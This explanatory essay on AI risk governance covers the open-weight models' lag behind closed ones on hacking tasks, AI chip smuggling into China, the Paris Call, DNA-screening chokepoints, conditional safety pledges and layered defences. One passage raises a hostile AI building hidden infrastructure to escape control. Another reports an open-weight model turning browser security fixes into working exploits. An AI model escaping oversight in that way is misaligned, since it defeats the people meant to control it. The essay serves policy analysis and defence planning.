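A safeguard on a closed model protects less if an equally capable open-weight model soon appears. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute measured how long open-weight models take to match closed ones at hacking. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models with earlier closed ones on 70 short tasks. It also tested them on simulated networks, including one where a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the 32-step attack.

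On the short tasks, the better open-weight model, GLM-5.2, performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On the simulated 32-step network, it got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI had found a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The models' safeguards hardly interfered with the testing, and price was no obstacle either. A long run on the network cost about $85 with the closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with the other open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro.

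Other measurements give similar delays. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average of about three months across many abilities in October 2025, and six to seven months for hacking skills in October 2026. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the average at four months, similar to the gap in ability between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. These figures come from different tests, so they don't show whether the gap is widening or narrowing overall, but all are well under a year. AISI also warns that open-weight models may take longer to match the unusually large jump that two closed models made in April 2026.

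Suppose a closed developer blocked every attempt to misuse a new ability, and an open-weight developer matched that ability five months later. The closed developer's safeguard would have stopped impatient and unskilled users, but it would only have delayed a patient attacker by five months. That delay is still worth having if defenders use it well. Yet the rules often leave out open-weight models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported in August that the White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models for hacking risk had so far not included open ones.

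Many companies that publish open weights break no rule, but a stranger who later downloads the model may break one. AISI recognises that open weights have benefits, such as letting a hospital or a government run a model without sending its data to anyone.

### How many chips have smugglers moved?

Chip smuggling provides a rare measurement of what happens when one side bans something without the other's agreement. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Reselling those chips is not illegal in China, so the US largely has to enforce its restrictions before the chips arrive.

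Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle estimate is about a third of China's total AI computing power and 3% of the world's.

Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. First, it added up public allegations about chips leaving legal supply chains, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced that total to account for claims that might be false and chips that might not have arrived, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. Second, it estimated how many dealers were selling smuggled chips in China and how many each sold. The two methods gave middle estimates of about 530,000 and 700,000.

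The weakest part of the estimate is the detection rate. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists uncover about a quarter of the smuggling, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allows for anything from 10% to 80%. If the true rate is near the top of that range, the total may not be much larger than the amount already publicly known.

Earlier estimates also suggest large-scale smuggling. The American think tank CNAS (2025) put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at about 140,000, with a very wide range. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with such smuggling, though discrepancies in trade data can have innocent causes.

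Smuggled chips will probably be missing from any inspector's register. Someone who gathered a tenth of the middle estimate, or 66,000 chips, in one place could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about 18 days if each chip performed 10^15 operations a second, or in 35 days at half that speed.

The export controls haven't failed completely. Smuggled chips can cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, and China has less computing power than it would if anyone could sell it chips. But in terms of the earlier example, the controls seem to stop well under 95% of attempts.

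### Who stayed out of the Paris Call

The French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, although the American treasury secretary joined the discussions. Ten days after countries and companies sign a safety declaration, it is usually hard to say what has changed.

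Stanciuc counted six countries and ten companies among the signatories. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), as the Dutch government published it the next day, lists nine companies and nine countries, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. By either count, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but the two countries that lead in AI did not.

Even the signatories accepted few firm duties. They set no shared limits on risk, and the developers promised to support independent testing only "where appropriate". The developers also agreed to build ways of shutting down models "within their control", which excludes every copy of an open-weight model that somebody else has downloaded. The text acknowledges the danger of people removing safeguards but commits nobody to a particular remedy.

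Staying out of the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) doesn't prove that a developer is dangerous. Google publishes detailed safety reports, and three weeks after the Call the head of its AI laboratory endorsed a global pact to keep humans in control. The absences matter more because a French or Canadian company that takes costly precautions still has to compete with American and Chinese companies whose governments have promised nothing. The Call's signatories recognise that no state or company can manage the risks of AI alone.

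### Chokepoints that bind the unwilling

One reply to the objection is to regulate a chokepoint, which is something everyone needs and only a few suppliers can provide. If those suppliers comply, the customer's intentions matter much less. Synthetic DNA and advanced chips are the main candidates.

A single DNA supplier that doesn't screen orders can defeat the screening at all the others, but reporting refused orders can largely fix this. Suppose 49 of 50 suppliers screen every order, and an attacker tries them in a random sequence without knowing which one doesn't. If refusals have no consequences, the attacker always gets the DNA. If every refusal produces a report that leads to an arrest 30% of the time, the attacker reaches the unscreened supplier before being caught in only about 7% of cases. An attacker who already knows which supplier doesn't screen avoids this risk, so the gap is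 still worth closing.

Chip controls are better at restricting who can train models than who can run them. In a July 2026 position on open-weight models, Anthropic argued that these controls can hold back developers beyond the reach of American law because China can't yet make enough advanced chips of its own. It conceded that copying from American models still lets Chinese developers get within a few months of the frontier. Running a trained model takes much less computing power than training one. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match frontier performance within a year. Millions of people already own such chips, so chip controls can't prevent them from running these models.

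Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that runs only proven code, which would also constrain malicious users and downloaded models. When a critic suggested that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure somewhere hidden, Omohundro called the problem potentially huge. He said his designs for a safe end state require all AI to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he thinks the period before then carries the highest risk. He hopes that sensors which provably reveal only agreed events could let countries search for hidden systems without spying on each other, but he admits he doesn't yet understand how this would play out.

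Replacing the world's frontier chips could take around four to eight years after manufacturers begin serious work. A hypothetical risk of 2% a year in the meantime would add up to about 15% over eight years, even if the hardware worked perfectly afterwards. The scheme would therefore give little protection against non-compliers during the years when its author expects it to be needed most.

### Pledges that depend on rivals

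A conditional agreement can help developers who would gladly slow down if their competitors did. It takes effect only when enough rivals have joined, so nobody has to go first. If ten developers all want a slowdown but each will join only after two others have, none of them will start. With a contract that binds no one until eight have signed, each can sign without risking its position.

Requiring more developers to sign before an agreement takes effect leaves fewer outside it, but makes it less likely to take effect at all. If each of ten developers has an independent 95% chance of signing, an agreement that requires all ten has only a 60% chance of taking effect. Requiring eight raises that to about 99% but allows two developers to stay outside, and those two may be the most reckless. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is still not in force because it requires ratification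 by 44 named countries, and several of them haven't ratified it.

Anthropic's policy contains a milder form of this idea. The company says it will aim to follow its industry-wide recommendations where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Williams and Freund describe this as a reversal. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards that it could weaken if competitors didn't match them. Now it starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors do the same. Two companies with this new kind of policy could wait for each other indefinitely.

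The word "confident" also makes the promise depend on monitoring. If Anthropic discovered a rival's breach within a month, keeping its side would set it back about a month, but if discovery took a year, it could lose the race. The Institute for Progress recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify them, which would keep a later agreement possible even if neither government wants one now. That seems sensible, because building the checks takes longer than signing a treaty.

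Conditional agreements do not restrain a malicious user, who does not care what anyone else does. They could still help indirectly if the leading open-weight developers agreed to withhold the few models such a user would most want.

### Making attacks fail

The remaining reply is to assume that some people will get dangerous AI and try to make their attacks fail or do less damage. Britain's Safeguarded AI programme has moved in this direction. A hospital that fixes its software or stores protective masks is safer from every kind of attacker, including ones nobody has identified, and it doesn't need an agreement with any of them.

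No single defence has to be very good if several work independently. Three barriers that each stop 63% of attempts would together stop about 95%, because 0.37^3 is roughly 0.05. In practice the barriers may fail together. For example, a new virus that evades tests for known diseases may well evade existing vaccines too.

Defences also have to improve as dangerous AI spreads. Suppose ten dangerous actors each have a 10% chance of attempting an attack in a given year. If a barrier stops 95% of attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds that year is about 5%. If cheaper models raised the number of such actors to 100, that chance would rise to about 39% with the same barrier, and the barrier would have to stop 99.5% of attempts to keep it at about 5%.

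AISI treats the delay before open-weight models catch up as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models while attackers lack them. Software defenders can do a lot in four to seven months, but attackers are getting faster too. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. A defender may therefore need to deliver a fix within days of publishing it.

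Open models can help defenders too. The Next Web reported that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Delangue's point fits a software company such as Hugging Face better than it fits most hospitals.

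This reply is weakest for biology. The technology news site The Decoder reported Amodei's view that a sufficiently capable model could help turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while building defences would take years even in the best case. AISI's measurements cover only hacking, so the delay for biological skills may be longer or shorter. If it were also about half a year, even the new American rules on DNA orders would come too late, because they take about 11 months to come fully into force.
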